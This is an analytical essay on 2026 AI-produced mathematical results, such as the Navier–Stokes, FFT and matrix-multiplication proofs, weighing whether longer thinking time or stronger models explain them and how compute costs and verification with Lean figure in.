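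The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a Unique Games proof for years. Moshkovitz's first reaction to the AI proof, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), was that the paper reads like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with many references to earlier work and little explanation of how that work helps. But Moshkovitz also found a completely new construction in the paper. People were making progress on the problem too, and three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumors of an AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

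Another October result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Computing it directly for n samples takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, in use since the 1960s, takes about n log n, so a million samples need about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. OpenAI's new algorithm shows that n log n is not the limit. It replaces log n with log n raised to a power very slightly below 1. For a million samples, that saves less than one step in a billion, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

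The model's first answer was also far from the best. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that on November 24, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can do better in the standard linear-circuit model. For a million samples, the formula gives about 4.5 million operations, but it leaves out a constant factor that could be large.

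On December 2, Anthropic released a five-page paper, credited to its model Claude, on another famous problem, the invariant subspace problem. It concerns operators, which are rules that move every vector in a space in a consistent way. An operator that rotates ordinary space around an axis, for example, keeps vectors along the axis on it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a setting used in quantum mechanics) similarly keeps the vectors of some closed subspace within that subspace. The subspace must be smaller than the whole space and contain more than the zero vector.

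The paper builds an operator that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The length of a proof doesn't show how long the model thought. A counterexample that fits in five pages can take a long search to find. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November, and that the Lean version runs to 17.4 million lines. Much of that length comes from spelling out steps that a human reader would take for granted.

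### How much did the models think?

OpenAI has published some figures on computation, but in different forms for different results.

| Result (2026) | Model | Computation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem, May | Unreleased reasoning model | A curve of success against inference compute |
| Ten problems, August | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | Tokens worth about $2,000 in total |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Newer unreleased model | About 130 billion output tokens |
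| 372 problems, October | Newer unreleased model | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |

The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, although people substantially improved on the result within weeks. In Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that OpenAI had tuned the model for long chains of thought.

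OpenAI's curve for this problem shows that the same model found a valid proof more often when it had more inference compute. This is good evidence that thinking time helps with research mathematics, but it fits claim (a) unless the success rate at small budgets was practically zero. The curve also covers only one problem, which OpenAI had a reason to chart because the model had solved it.

The August figure leaves out problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read this as up to $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated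 a rumor that the number was about 500. If the rumor is right and failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI's $200 figure works out to about $10,000 per solved problem.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the three-hour average for October. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 per result. Accounting for the failures in the same way multiplies the cost by about 11.

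Older models could also have used token budgets this large, since McFadyen and colleagues gave models released as early as 2025 between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt. The length of thinking alone is therefore unlikely to explain the October results.

Some efforts were much longer than the average. One of the October papers proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of compute. Some papers also build on others. The one on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two new results from the same release, so the thinking behind it includes the thinking behind those two.

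The phrase "three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking" gives an amount of compute without specifying how the model used it. OpenAI has described an earlier Pro version as using parallel computation, so a result may have come from one long chain of thought or from several attempts at once, even if a person sent only one prompt.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in finite time under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that a fluid can, if a suitable smooth force acts on it. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

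The 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. Willison (2026) estimated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* a cost of $15 million for all 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on this and other problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the actual cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

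The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, so each used no more than about 13 million tokens on average, roughly what a single October result took. Individual agents didn't think for unusually long, but they sent each other 2.7 million messages. This resembles the experiment by Wang and colleagues in which teams that shared notes did far better than the same number of separate agents.

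It is also the best evidence here that a very large budget can extend what a model can do. It isn't a clean test, because people changed several things along the way:

- They gave different groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof.
- When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, they moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution.
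- They had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

OpenAI's account doesn't include a run on the same problem with one agent, or with 10,000 agents but without these changes. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell whether the extra agents, the better model or the guidance produced the result.

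The agents also started from a human strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed, but their method needed a force that wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine describes making the force smooth as the remaining hurdle, and AI succeeded at that step.

### Could older models have done it?

The most useful comparison would give an older model far more compute on the same problems, and one chart comes close. On selected open problems, OpenAI's new model reached a success rate of nearly 48%, almost three times Astra's highest rate, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Astra's highest rate was therefore about 16%. The chart compares each model's best rate, so a larger budget within the tested range wouldn't have closed the gap.

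The selection of problems weakens this evidence. In October, the new model solved or advanced only about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried, so the problems in the chart were unusually favorable to it. If OpenAI chose some of them because the new model had already solved them, the comparison exaggerates its lead.

The problem about frictionless fluids offers a second, rougher comparison. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on it for almost a year, relying heavily on Claude and on Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol in the latter. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof for a fluid with a smooth force acting on it. OpenAI's newer model then proved the case with no force in about 50 hours. The second result is stronger because zero force is a special case of a smooth force.

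So older models had helped two expert mathematicians solve a weaker version, over much more calendar time. This suggests that the newer model was more capable. But nobody has compared the token counts, and OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, some of the older models' long thinking went into the newer model's training, much as it does when developers deliberately train models on solutions that models have found.

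The dates also suggest that new capability mattered. OpenAI began training the new model on August 28. By September 21 it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the pace surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI's model also excluded part of the region where zeros might lie in the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic's models proved the full hypothesis about seven weeks later. But thinking time could have grown over the same weeks, so the dates alone can't show whether new capability or longer thinking produced these results.

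A proper test would use a list of problems chosen before any model had tried them. In terms of P(t, m, b), the success rate for a given task, model and token budget, the figures to compare are

P(t, old, 100b) and P(t, new, b),

along with P(t, old, b) and P(t, new, 100b) to show what the extra budget does for each model. If the old model with 100 times the tokens does as well as the new one, thinking time can replace the better model on those problems. If it keeps failing, the new model has added something that this much thinking can't buy.

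Such a test is affordable. If an old model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in an October-sized run, 300 separate runs would have about a 95% chance of solving it at least once. At $100 to $1,000 a run, they would cost $30,000 to $300,000 per problem, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort. Some teams of agents would be worth testing as well.

### FrontierMath's hardest tier

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. Astra's score comes from a revised version of the test, so the questions weren't exactly the same, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

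Longer thinking alone probably doesn't explain the gain either. At the average rate that McFadyen and colleagues measured on FrontierMath (11.7 points for ten times as many tokens), a gain of 92 points would take almost eight tenfold increases, or around 70 million times as many tokens. This is only a rough illustration, because their sample was small and they tested different models.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI's training may have helped mathematics most. Another possible explanation is that mathematics gains more from long thinking than software tasks do, as McFadyen and colleagues found.

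### Search with a fixed model

A scaffold can also find new results by searching, without any change to the model. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is software that gives any version of the program a score. The scaffold then repeats these steps:

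1. It picks an earlier program from a database and puts it in a prompt, with other successful programs and their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The scaffold stores promising versions, which become starting points for later changes.

Most changes make the program worse or break it, and the evaluator discards them using little compute. The database keeps small improvements, so later proposals can build on them, whereas separate attempts each start from scratch.

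On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (grids of 16 numbers each) with 48 multiplications. The previous best for complex numbers, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, took 49.

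Tests on two problems, finding fast matrix multiplication methods and packing spheres around a central one, measured how much each part of the system contributed. Results got worse when every proposal started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and also when the system used only a small language model. Both the search and the strength of the model mattered, and neither fully made up for the other.

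Google's earlier system FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples and did benefit from stronger models. The comparison gives a sense of how much sampling a stronger model can replace. But AlphaEvolve also gave its models more context and let them rewrite whole files, so the thousandfold reduction in samples isn't due to the models alone.

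Matrix multiplication also shows a limit of this kind of search. The usual method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n³ steps. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81, and applying AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications repeatedly to larger matrices takes about n^2.79. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November they proved that it can go no lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the November proof more shocking because it applies to every possible method.

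AlphaEvolve's evaluator could score a particular method but not a claim about every possible method. A proof checker can verify such a claim, but it usually gives no partial credit for a promising idea in an unfinished proof. A program that mutates and scores candidates therefore gets much less feedback to guide its search, and the model has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Chips

Engineers describe much of a digital chip in code, which makes chip design well suited to this kind of search. Software can simulate the circuit, check that a changed version behaves like the original and estimate its speed, size and power use.

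AlphaEvolve simplified part of a circuit for Google's AI chips by removing bits that the calculation didn't need. Google's engineers checked the change and put it into an upcoming chip. The gain was modest because the standard design software later found the same saving independently. People had chosen the circuit, written the working version and defined what counted as correct.

OpenAI has reported gains of up to 14% on an AMD graphics design, though that is the best case, not a typical one. Improving an existing design, even by a lot, is a narrower achievement than creating one, because the starting design already settles most of the decisions. We also can't tell how much longer thinking contributed without results for the same agent at smaller budgets.

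The earlier results from *AnalogLayoutWorld* suggest that extra tokens don't easily make up for a weaker model in chip design either.

### Checkable answers and cheap attempts

In all these fields, a large number of failures is acceptable if checking is reliable. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 90% of the October problems, and most of AlphaEvolve's proposals fail. A researcher who spent years on each attempt couldn't accept so many failures.

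AlphaEvolve makes thousands of attempts at one problem, while the October effort mostly prompted the model once for each of thousands of problems. Trying many problems finds the ones that happen to suit the model, but it doesn't help someone who needs the answer to a particular question. The model had about a 6% chance of completely solving a problem picked at random from the October list.

Mathematics became much easier to check during 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an earlier model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By autumn, models were writing many of the Lean proofs, which a computer can check. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant to prove, because the computer will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. This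 is fairly easy for the zeta result because its statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

More than half of the October results came without a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians have to check them by hand. The papers are long and often badly explained, and checking a result can easily cost more than the $100 to $1,000 of computing that produced it.
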